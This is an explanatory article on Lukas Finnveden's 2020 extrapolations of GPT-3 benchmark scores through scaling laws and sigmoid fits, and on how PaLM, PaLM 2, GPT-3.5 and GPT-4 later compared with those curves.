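# Lukas Finnveden's 2020 extrapolations of GPT benchmark scores, and how they held up

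## What did Finnveden set out to predict?

In December 2020, the researcher Lukas Finnveden asked how fast language models would improve on existing tests if developers simply made them larger. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, piece by piece, from a very large body of writing. The best known at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier that year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) had reported how GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design scored on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, Finnveden (2020) fitted curves to those scores and extended them to models that nobody had yet built. He called any such successor "GPT-N".

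Finnveden cared about benchmark scores because they might be evidence about when AI would transform the economy. That could happen through one generally intelligent model used everywhere, or through specialised systems that take over one task after another, and he wanted to know what he could learn from the scores about either route. The question was close to his job. Forethought's profile page *Lukas Finnveden* lists him as a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and, before that, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

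Finnveden would not have been very impressed if engineers had trained a model further on one particular benchmark and it had reached the human score. Models often beat a benchmark surprisingly early because its questions contain statistical regularities that they can exploit without the reasoning a person would use. He would have been much more impressed by a single model that reached human level on almost all the benchmarks after seeing at most 100 examples from each. A model has less chance to pick up spurious patterns from so few examples, and success on almost all the benchmarks would suggest that many other tasks, some of them worth money, were within reach too.

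### The models and the tests

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest model. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At Finnveden's rate of about 1.4 tokens per word, that is a little over 200 billion words.

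The scores he used come from few-shot testing. The tester puts worked examples into the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, then adds a new question and lets the model continue the text. The model gets no further training. The context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, limited the number of examples. It was 2,048 tokens for all eight models. Brown and colleagues also ran every test one-shot, with a single example, and zero-shot, with only an instruction.

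"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, discusses the tests under nine headings in its main text but plots the results in eleven groups in an appendix. Finnveden's eleven categories match those in the appendix: translation, question answering, reading comprehension, cloze and completion, Winograd-style tasks, common-sense reasoning, SAT analogies, SuperGLUE (a standard suite of eight language tests), adversarial inference, arithmetic and word scrambles.

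The sample questions that Finnveden collected give a sense of the difficulty. In Winograd-style tasks, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school"; "he" is Robert, but grammar alone doesn't settle that. In completion tasks, the model must choose the right ending. One describes a dog running around to avoid a bath, and the sensible ending of the four offered is that the woman gets the dog wet before it escapes again. The trivia questions mostly test memory, such as the name of the 1961 commando film inspired by the Allied campaign in the Dodecanese (*The Guns of Navarone*). Reading comprehension questions are about a supplied passage and sometimes require arithmetic, such as calculating how far a painting that sold for $16.3 million exceeded its high estimate of $12 million.

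ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) needs more explanation because it behaved unlike most of the other benchmarks. The model reads a short description and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the description, contradicts it, or might be true or false. One description defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, so the hypothesis that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat contradicts it. Researchers built the benchmark in three rounds. In each round, they trained a model on questions from earlier rounds, then asked workers to write new questions that the model would answer incorrectly.

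OpenAI created the last two categories itself. Arithmetic consists of ten sets of problems in plain English, such as 48 plus 76. In the scramble tasks, the model has to recover a word from a mangled version, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab".

GPT-3 could still improve a lot on most of these benchmarks. In Brown and colleagues' few-shot results, it picked the right ending 79.3% of the time on HellaSwag, a completion benchmark, compared with 95.6% for people. On Winogrande, a harder pronoun benchmark, it scored 77.7%, compared with 94.0% for people. On DROP, the source of the painting question, it scored 36.5 out of 100, while the best system trained specifically for that benchmark scored 89.1.

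Some of the scores may be slightly too high. GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, where test questions also appear, and OpenAI's attempt to filter them out partly failed because of a bug. Brown and colleagues therefore rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that showed no overlap with the training text. Most results hardly changed, but the team marked two benchmarks as suspect, the original Winograd set and the common-sense benchmark PIQA, where the score fell by about three points. That drop is small compared with the differences between the models.

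### Loss, compute and scaling laws

During training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training process adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that does. The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, or just loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over a long text. A lower loss means better predictions. The fourth of the eight models, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a loss of about 2.2 on text held back from training, which means that the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about one in nine.

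Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For models like these, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust each parameter. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³. Their smallest model took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute, a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

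A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects these quantities. The ones Finnveden used come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January of that year by a team mostly at OpenAI. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law. Where data is plentiful and training runs to convergence, the law for parameters is

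L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant that depends on the text and on how it is cut into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The law for compute has the same form with an exponent of roughly 0.05, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

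These gains are slow but very regular. They form straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues traced those lines over six or more orders of magnitude. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues then extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw only small departures from it.

### From loss to test scores

The scaling law predicts loss, but a forecast of loss is of little use to most people outside machine learning. Loss is an average over every token in a text, including punctuation, common phrases and the second halves of long words, while the answer to a benchmark question usually depends on a few tokens. A model's loss could therefore fall for a long time as it got better at the routine parts of language, without its arithmetic improving. Multiple-choice scores are also on a different scale, from the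 level of guessing to 100%, and the scaling law doesn't give the score that corresponds to a given loss.

Two-digit addition shows the difficulty. Going from 125 million parameters to 1.3 billion, and then to 13 billion, takes two roughly tenfold steps. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, each step should cut the loss by about a sixth. But the first step raised the few-shot score on addition from 2% to 4.5%, while the second raised it to 55.5%.

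Brown and colleagues had already seen that lower loss went with better scores across a broad range of tasks, but they did not use this to make a forecast. Finnveden did so by relating the benchmark scores to the models' losses, then using the scaling laws to estimate what it would take to lower the loss further. His forecast could go wrong if scores stopped following loss, or if the scaling laws misestimated what it would take to reach a given loss.

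### The pattern in the 2020 data

Before extrapolating, Finnveden plotted the few-shot scores in each category against the logarithm of the loss, after rescaling the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and an assumed maximum as 1. Most categories formed fairly straight lines. They improved at similar rates and began and ended at similar scores, which surprised him because tasks such as translation and trivia have little in common. He attributed this partly to researchers choosing benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, which was bound to put the scores in a similar range.

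The raw scores give a rough picture of the same thing. The table lists four few-shot results from Brown and colleagues, in per cent. OpenBookQA is a set of science questions in the common-sense category.

| Parameters | Training FLOP | SuperGLUE | OpenBookQA | Two-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 50.2 | 37.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 56.2 | 43.6 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
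| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 56.8 | 48.0 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 60.0 | 50.6 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 64.3 | 55.6 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 63.6 | 55.2 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 66.9 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 73.2 | 65.4 | 100.0 | 36.8 |

Scores on SuperGLUE and OpenBookQA rise with model size, with occasional dips, and most of the eleven categories look broadly similar. Scores on arithmetic and the scramble tasks stay low for several model sizes and then rise sharply, which Finnveden attributed mainly to the tasks being narrow. On the scramble task in which the model removes stray symbols from a word, accuracy went from 11% at 6.7 billion parameters to 27% at 13 billion and 67% at 175 billion. ANLI scores hardly change. Guessing gives about 33%, and only the largest model does clearly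 better, most visibly in the third round, where it reached 40%.

Finnveden concluded that GPT-3 performed roughly as well as the trend in smaller models would have predicted. The original paper's graph of average few-shot performance on 42 benchmarks bends upwards at the end, which could easily suggest that GPT-3 broke the trend. Finnveden attributed much of this bend to how the benchmarks were weighted. Ten of them test arithmetic, while the average category has about four and a half, so the sudden jump in arithmetic scores affects the average more than it should. When he gave each category equal weight, the acceleration became much milder.

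That conclusion seems right to me on the figures above, though it leans on very little data.

Each of the seven smaller models is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before. The largest is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so the evidence that the trend held at the top comes from one model. That gap cannot account for the whole jump in addition scores, since nearly half of the jump comes earlier, between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

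Because the overall trend was steady, Finnveden tentatively concluded that progress was less likely to stop abruptly than he had thought, and that scale alone was less likely to produce a very surprising jump across a wide range of tasks. He thought a sudden increase in spending could still produce such a jump.

### The original post and its updates

Finnveden updated the graphs twice. On 6 April 2022, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added the scores of PaLM, a new Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. By the six-times rule, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3. On 30 May 2023 he published a second update, which added Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 and replaced the 2020 scaling laws with the Chinchilla laws, a revised set that DeepMind had published in 2022.

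On 21 August 2023, Finnveden collected the three posts into a sequence named after the first, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. In its short introduction, he refers readers to the last post for the fullest graphs and to the first for the method and the reasons behind it (Finnveden, 2023).

Finnveden's published graphs seem to end with GPT-4. In November 2025 the sequence still held only those three posts. In the spring of that year, the newest entries on his LessWrong author page were about other subjects, such as how a small group might use AI to seize power.

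## How were the projections calculated, and do the assumptions hold?

Finnveden rescaled the benchmark scores, plotted them against each model's loss, and fitted curves to the points. He then worked out how many parameters and how much data and compute a model would need to reach the lower losses further along those curves.

### Rescaling the scores

Getting half the questions right is no better than guessing on a test with two options, but well above guessing on a test with four. Finnveden therefore replaced each raw score with a normalised score:

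(score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score a model would get by answering at random or by always giving the most common answer. Where Finnveden had a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. He had little to go on for translation, which is usually measured by BLEU, a rating from 0 to 100 of how closely the wording matches a human translation. He guessed that the highest possible BLEU score was 55.

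Questions in Winogrande, the harder pronoun benchmark, have two possible answers, so chance is 50%. People score 94.0%, and the maximum is set five points higher, at about 99%. GPT-3's few-shot score of 77.7% therefore becomes (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57. GPT-3 had nearly the same raw score on HellaSwag, 79.3%, but questions there have four options, so chance is only 25%. Five points above the human score would be more than 100%, so the maximum is set at 100%, and GPT-3's normalised score is 0.72. The table shows the same calculation for the few-shot scores that Brown and colleagues reported for all eight models.

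| Parameters | HellaSwag, % | Normalised | Winogrande, % | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5 | 0.11 | 51.3 | 0.03 |
| 350 million | 43.1 | 0.24 | 52.6 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 51.3 | 0.35 | 57.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 54.9 | 0.40 | 59.1 | 0.19 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9 | 0.51 | 62.6 | 0.26 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3 | 0.56 | 67.4 | 0.36 |
| 13 billion | 71.3 | 0.62 | 70.0 | 0.41 |
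| 175 billion | 79.3 | 0.72 | 77.7 | 0.57 |

On this scale, humans score about 0.90 on Winogrande and 0.94 on HellaSwag, so a projected score of 0.95 means slightly better than human. Finnveden called his normalisation "quite rough", and the results depend on the assumed maximum. If the real limit on Winogrande were the human score, GPT-3 would be at 0.63. GPT-3's BLEU score of 39.2 for French into English is 0.71 with a maximum of 55, but would be 0.87 with a maximum of 45.

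He then averaged the eleven categories with equal weight. He thought this was not ideal, because the eight tests in SuperGLUE together count only as much as the SAT analogies, which are a single, unusual test.

### Plotting against loss

Finnveden did not use model size as the horizontal axis, though it was the obvious choice, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than two for the largest. Finnveden wanted to know the best score achievable with a given amount of compute. By the scaling laws of the time, the small models were trained on far more data than a developer with a fixed compute budget would have used, so they did unusually well for their size. A straight line through scores plotted against size would therefore start too high and rise too slowly, and would underestimate larger models'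 scores.

Loss reflects both model size and the amount of data, so it avoids this problem. Finnveden read the losses off the training curves in the GPT-3 paper and took their logarithms. Since power laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, he could label the same axis with parameters, data or compute.

Finnveden wrote in the appendix to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that the crucial assumption behind this choice is that loss is a good proxy for benchmark performance. The method would fail if, at the same loss, small models trained on a lot of text were consistently better or worse at the benchmarks than large models trained on little text. He did not need to assume that all benchmarks improve at the same speed.

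The loss axis also had a known problem, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero and a plain power law must eventually fail. Finnveden expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute even if the loss began to flatten. He thought the steady relationship was between the reducible loss, the part a better model could still remove, and the benchmark errors a better model could still avoid.

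### Lines and sigmoids

Finnveden expected each benchmark to follow some kind of S-shaped curve. A model starts by guessing, improves quickly as it picks up useful rules of thumb, and then approaches the maximum slowly. Noisy points from the lower part of such a curve do not show where it will bend, so he fitted two simple shapes and compared them. One was a straight line. The other was a sigmoid, whose standard form is

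s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here s is the normalised score, x is minus the logarithm of the loss L, x₀ is the point where s reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. When s is close to 1, the remaining error 1 − s is roughly proportional to L^k, so it shrinks as a power of the loss, much as the loss shrinks as a power of compute.

Finnveden thought the straight lines might be decent up to about 90% of the maximum and too optimistic after that. He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess, but thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, because a sigmoid begins to level off just after 50%, while the points so far looked straight and might stay that way up to 80 or 90%. He admitted that this was speculation. Scores on ANLI, arithmetic and the scramble tasks clearly didn't follow straight lines, so he drew no lines for them. He fitted sigmoids to everything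 except ANLI.

The choice of curve changes the forecast a lot. Suppose a straight line touches a sigmoid at its midpoint and has the same slope there. The sigmoid then takes about 1.6 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as the line to go from 0.5 to 0.95. If the line takes three, the sigmoid takes almost five.

### From loss to compute

To turn a loss into a model, Finnveden used a law from Kaplan and colleagues that covers parameters and data together:

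L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The law gives the loss of a model trained on its data until further training stops helping, which may take several passes over the same text.

Many combinations of N and D give the same loss. Finnveden wanted the one with the smallest 6ND, which is the compute for a single pass through the data. Write r for α_N/α_D, about 0.74, A for (N_c/N)^r and B for D_c/D. A fixed loss fixes the sum A + B. The product ND is proportional to 1 / (A^(1/r) × B), so it is smallest when A^(1/r) × B is largest, and with a fixed sum that happens when B = rA. The best amount of data for a model of size N is therefore

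D = (D_c / r) × (N / N_c)^r

and putting this back into the law gives

L = (1 + r)^α_D × (N_c / N)^α_N

For a model with 10¹² parameters, N_c/N is 64, so A is about 21.5 and B about 15.9. The data is 1.8 × 10¹³ / 15.9, or about 1.13 × 10¹² tokens. The loss is 37.4^0.103, or about 1.45. The training compute, 6ND, is about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-3's. Starting from this model, ten times the compute is enough to train a model 3.8 times as large on 2.7 times the data, which lowers the loss by about 10%.

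Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated compute. A 1% error in the loss changes the required compute by about a quarter, and a 5% error changes it about threefold. Errors of that size are quite possible, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their constants to WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, while the GPT-3 losses come from a different mixture of text. Kaplan and colleagues also published a second set of constants, from separate fits to parameters and to data. Finnveden found that these made his final estimates two to five times as large. At a loss of 1.45 they give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the figure above.

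### Two laws that contradict each other

The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data, cannot hold indefinitely alongside L(N, D). A model has to see each token at least once, so the smallest 6ND that gives a particular loss under L(N, D) is the minimum training compute for that loss. As compute grows, loss falls with an exponent of 0.050 under the compute law, but only about 0.044 under L(N, D), even with the best split of compute between model size and data. The compute law therefore eventually predicts reaching a loss with less than the minimum compute.

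The two scaling laws conflict because they imply different rates of data growth. Under the compute law, the number of training tokens grows only as about C^0.27, where C is compute. Avoiding overfitting, where a model learns its training text at the expense of new text, requires the number to grow as about C^0.54. Finnveden's best explanation was that larger models learn more from each token and need fewer passes through the data, and that only the compute law captures this effect. But a model needs at least one pass to finish learning from its data. He reasoned that once models are large enough to need only one, L(N, D), which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and tokens D, should be the better guide, and the compute should be 6ND. He estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters.

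Below that size, Finnveden's formula underestimates the compute needed. GPT-3 used about six times the minimum compute that the formula gives for its loss, and he thought the formula was unlikely to underestimate by more than that.

Where the changeover happens is very uncertain. The exponents are so close that the two lines are almost parallel, so a small change in the constants moves their meeting point a long way. The lines meet at about 6 × 10¹¹ parameters with the separately fitted constants, and at about 4 × 10¹³ with the constants Finnveden used for his projections. Kaplan and colleagues, who compared the laws in a slightly different way, got about 10¹² parameters but warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

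They also suggested, more boldly, that the meeting point, at a loss of roughly 1.7, might be where a model has extracted everything predictable from text. In that case, the loss would level off there or earlier, and Finnveden's axis would extend well past the end of the trend. He did not adopt this interpretation, and in 2022 the Chinchilla laws replaced both formulas.

### Does equal loss mean equal skill?

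For the projections to hold, the loss estimate must be good, models with the same loss must perform equally well on the benchmarks, and the relationship between loss and score must stay regular beyond the largest model tested. Later research supports the assumption about equal loss fairly well, within limits, but gives much less support for extending the relationship to larger models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review research showing that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their training data is the same. In a 2025 study they cite, this held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and how the text is split into tokens. They also plotted accuracy on several simple benchmarks against loss for two language model designs that place one component differently, and both designs followed the same trend. This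 check addresses the failure that Finnveden worried about, but the models in the comparison had at most 134 million parameters, so on its own it is weak evidence about models the size of GPT-3.

The condition about training data is important. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

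This problem doesn't affect Finnveden's original fit, because the eight models were trained on the same mixture of text and Brown and colleagues measured their losses on the same held-out text. It arises when he places another company's model on the axis.

Extending the curves is harder to defend. The 2025 paper also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Even on the same task, CommonsenseQA, one research group's scores rose and fell while another's improved smoothly. These findings are compatible with the ones about equal loss, because two models with the same loss can have the same skill even when nobody could have predicted that skill from weaker models.

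The GPT-3 results are similarly irregular, and not only on ANLI and arithmetic. On CommitmentBank, one of the eight SuperGLUE tests, the few-shot scores from the smallest model to the largest are 42.9, 58.9, 53.6, 69.6, 67.9, 60.7, 66.1 and 82.1%. Finnveden's averages smooth out much of this irregularity, so the 39% figure gives more reason to doubt his curves for single categories than the average.

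### Is a sigmoid the right curve?

Ethan Caballero, a machine-learning researcher who helped develop an alternative called the broken neural scaling law, objected that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately. That law's formula joins several power laws with smooth bends, so the rate of improvement in one stretch need not determine the rate in the next. A sigmoid, however, is symmetrical, so how fast a model's score rises above chance also determines how fast it approaches the maximum.

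Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extrapolate a line from the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law to the points above about 50%. This would assume that early progress is little help in predicting how quickly models approach the maximum, which he found plausible.

The table above shows how little data the compromise would have had in 2020. Four of the eight models score above 0.5 on HellaSwag, and only GPT-3 does on Winogrande. Caballero's objection to the sigmoid is sound, but following it would not have given Finnveden a better forecast at the time. Lourie and colleagues point out that if the curve changes form at some scale, results from below that scale cannot show what happens above it, however flexible the formula.

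### The sudden gains in arithmetic and scrambles

Finnveden thought scores on arithmetic and word scrambles jumped because the tasks are so narrow that once a model begins to get the trick, it can easily apply it every time. The arithmetic results partly fit this explanation. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation, not just recalling answers. But a single trick for addition should also work on longer numbers, and GPT-3's score fell from 100% with two digits to 80.2% with three, about 25% with four and about 10% with five.

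The essayist Gwern Branwen attributed small models' poor performance on arithmetic and word-scrambling tasks partly to tokenization. GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than separate letters and digits, so it must learn how each token is spelled before it can rearrange a word. Numbers pose the same problem, since a token may contain several digits. If he is right, we can infer less about arithmetic from the long flat stretch before the jump than it seems. Brown and colleagues had already noted the problem for the scramble tasks.

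The scores on those tasks are inconclusive. GPT-3 did best at removing stray symbols, where the punctuation mark or space between letters probably causes the letters to be encoded separately. That fits Branwen's explanation, but this is also the only scramble task that keeps the letters in their original order, so it may just be easier. The result for reversed words is harder for Finnveden to explain, because the trick is very simple and yet GPT-3 got only 0.44% of them right. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they receive tokens of this kind or single characters.

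Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring. An arithmetic answer counts only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%, so steady improvement can look like a jump. Lourie and colleagues note in their 2025 review that using a different measure removes some of these jumps but not others.

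How much the jumps matter for the forecast depends on which explanation is right. If narrow tasks really improve suddenly, a narrow but economically valuable task could too, and Finnveden accepted that further scaling might then bring surprises. If the encoding or the scoring produced the jumps, they are much weaker evidence that other tasks will improve suddenly.

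## Did PaLM, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 land on the curves?

PaLM was the cleanest test of the 2020 curves. After Google published PaLM's benchmark scores in April 2022, Finnveden added them to his old graph without refitting the sigmoids, so the curves were still fitted only to the eight GPT-3 models.

### PaLM against the original curves

Google did not report a loss for PaLM that could be compared with GPT-3's, so Finnveden worked out PaLM's position from its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The Kaplan formula, with the constants from his original projections, gives a loss of about 1.52. Google's split of compute between model size and data was also almost exactly optimal under the Kaplan laws, by which a model of that size should be trained on about 720 billion tokens.

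Finnveden reported in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* that PaLM's average across the categories was right on trend. SuperGLUE was above its curve, and common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs. Cloze and completion, Winograd-style tasks and question answering were below theirs. PaLM also did much better than GPT-3 on ANLI, for which Finnveden had drawn no curve. He thought a rapid gain there was unsurprising if progress on the benchmark was roughly S-shaped.

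He didn't rely much on the average, because weighting every category equally is arbitrary. He also thought PaLM was really somewhat below trend, because two years had passed since the GPT-3 paper and he would have expected better training methods by then. PaLM's developers did claim some improvements, so he found it slightly disappointing that the model only matched the old curve.

There may also be an error in the opposite direction. GPT-3's measured loss was slightly worse than the scaling laws predicted for its compute, while PaLM's position is calculated as if its loss matched the prediction. If PaLM also fell short, it belongs further left, where the curves are lower, and its scores were better relative to the curves than they look. Determining which correction is larger would require PaLM's actual loss.

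PaLM was also a fairly easy test for the extrapolations. It used only about eight times GPT-3's compute, and Google had followed the same scaling strategy as OpenAI. Commenters on Finnveden's post were not surprised that the trend continued, and one asked how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on a different principle, would compare.

### The move to the Chinchilla laws

DeepMind's researchers had concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Under the Kaplan laws, the best amount of data grows as roughly the 0.7 power of model size. Under the Chinchilla laws it grows roughly in proportion to model size. The new formula for loss has a constant of 1.69, which no model can remove, and a reducible part:

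reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. For PaLM they are about 0.04 and 0.19, so limited data accounts for most of the 0.23 total. Doubling PaLM's parameters would have lowered its reducible loss by about 0.009, and doubling its tokens by about 0.034. With the best split of compute between parameters and tokens under this formula, a developer could have matched PaLM's reducible loss with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over a quarter of what Google used.

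In April 2022, Finnveden tried to relabel his old axis but found that the two teams' losses were not comparable. Gwern Branwen pointed out that losses per token are in different units when the tokens and the text differ.

To get around this in his May 2023 update, Finnveden took each GPT-3 model's published loss, used the Kaplan laws to find the smallest combination of parameters and tokens that would produce it, and put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula. For PaLM he used the actual parameters and tokens.

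He treated the GPT-3 models differently because OpenAI had probably trained the smaller ones with settings that wasted much of their data. Putting the true token counts into the formula would have made the small models look better than they were. The two methods' estimates of equivalent compute differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest model and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. His method also assumes that OpenAI's and DeepMind's researchers were about equally good at training models when they split compute according to the Kaplan laws.

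With curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM, the new axis lowered the compute at which the average reaches 90% from about 10²⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentyfold drop. Finnveden had not yet added any new scores, so the whole drop came from a better estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss. In 2022, a commenter had extended the lines on DeepMind's graphs by eye and guessed at a hundredfold drop. Finnveden objected that this ignored the faster growth in data that he had already built into his projections.

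### PaLM 2

PaLM 2 was a weaker test because Google did not disclose its size. Finnveden relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which put the model at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that implies about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The leaked balance between parameters and tokens differed from the Chinchilla recommendation, and he could only guess why, so he allowed for equivalent compute anywhere between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

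Google reported one-shot scores for PaLM 2, so Finnveden redrew the graph with one-shot scores for GPT-3 and PaLM as well. The pattern across categories was about the same as for PaLM. PaLM 2's average was slightly above trend at the lower compute estimate and slightly below it at the higher one. The result is compatible with the curve, but because PaLM 2's compute is uncertain by a factor of 3.6, only scores far from the curve would have contradicted it.

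### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute. Finnveden used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the research organisation Epoch AI, about 64 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that GPT-4 was as good as a model with the best Chinchilla split of that compute between size and data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using, so each curve on his GPT-4 graph represents a single benchmark and is noisier than before.

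GPT-4 scored above the curve on the harder set of questions in ARC, a school science benchmark. It scored below the curve on Winogrande and DROP, and about where Finnveden expected on HellaSwag. The average was right on trend. Finnveden suggested that "slightly under" might be fairer, because he expected algorithmic improvements and fine-tuning to make GPT-4 better than its compute alone implied. The point about fine-tuning does not apply, because OpenAI ran these benchmarks on the base model, before training it on human feedback.

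This was not a clean test of the 2020 forecast, because Finnveden had refitted the curves to include PaLM and moved them to the new axis. High scores require much less compute on the new axis than on the old one, so a model on trend in the 2023 graph reached its scores with less compute than the 2020 graph predicted.

Finnveden did not plot GPT-3.5, which came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The table compares the three models, using GPT-3's few-shot scores from Brown and colleagues and the other models' scores from OpenAI's report. DROP's F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row normalises the Winogrande scores as before, using new calculations rather than Finnveden's published values.

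| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, % | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| ARC, challenge set, % | 51.5 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| Winogrande, % | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| DROP, F1 | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| Winogrande, normalised | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

OpenAI lists PaLM's Winogrande score as 85.1%, which is 0.72 on the normalised scale. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute and scored 0.15 higher. GPT-4 used perhaps eight times PaLM's compute but gained only another 0.05. Some slowing is normal near the top of a sigmoid, but GPT-4 would have reached about 0.83, or a raw score of 91%, if it had stayed on the same curve.

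GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-3 on every benchmark, but this does not test the curves, because OpenAI did not disclose the compute needed to place GPT-3.5 on the horizontal axis. Inferring its compute from a score and the curve would put the model on the curve by construction. Different benchmarks would also imply different amounts of compute. On Winogrande, GPT-3.5 is about halfway between GPT-3 and PaLM, but on DROP it is about four-fifths of the way to PaLM, which scored 70.8 with a single example.

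OpenAI could run a better test because it knew its own compute, while Finnveden had to guess at compute and compare companies with different methods. OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used it to predict the final loss on OpenAI's internal code, and were very accurate. Before training ended, they also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. This is strong evidence that loss is predictable for a developer that keeps its methods fixed.

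### Why the averages held and single benchmarks missed

An average can be on trend even when most of the scores in it are not, because misses in opposite directions cancel. If each of eleven categories typically missed its curve by 0.10 on the normalised scale, and the misses were independent, the average would typically miss by only 0.03. With the four benchmarks available for GPT-4, it would typically miss by 0.05. Mistakes that affect every benchmark at once, such as a wrong estimate of GPT-4's compute, do not cancel in this way.

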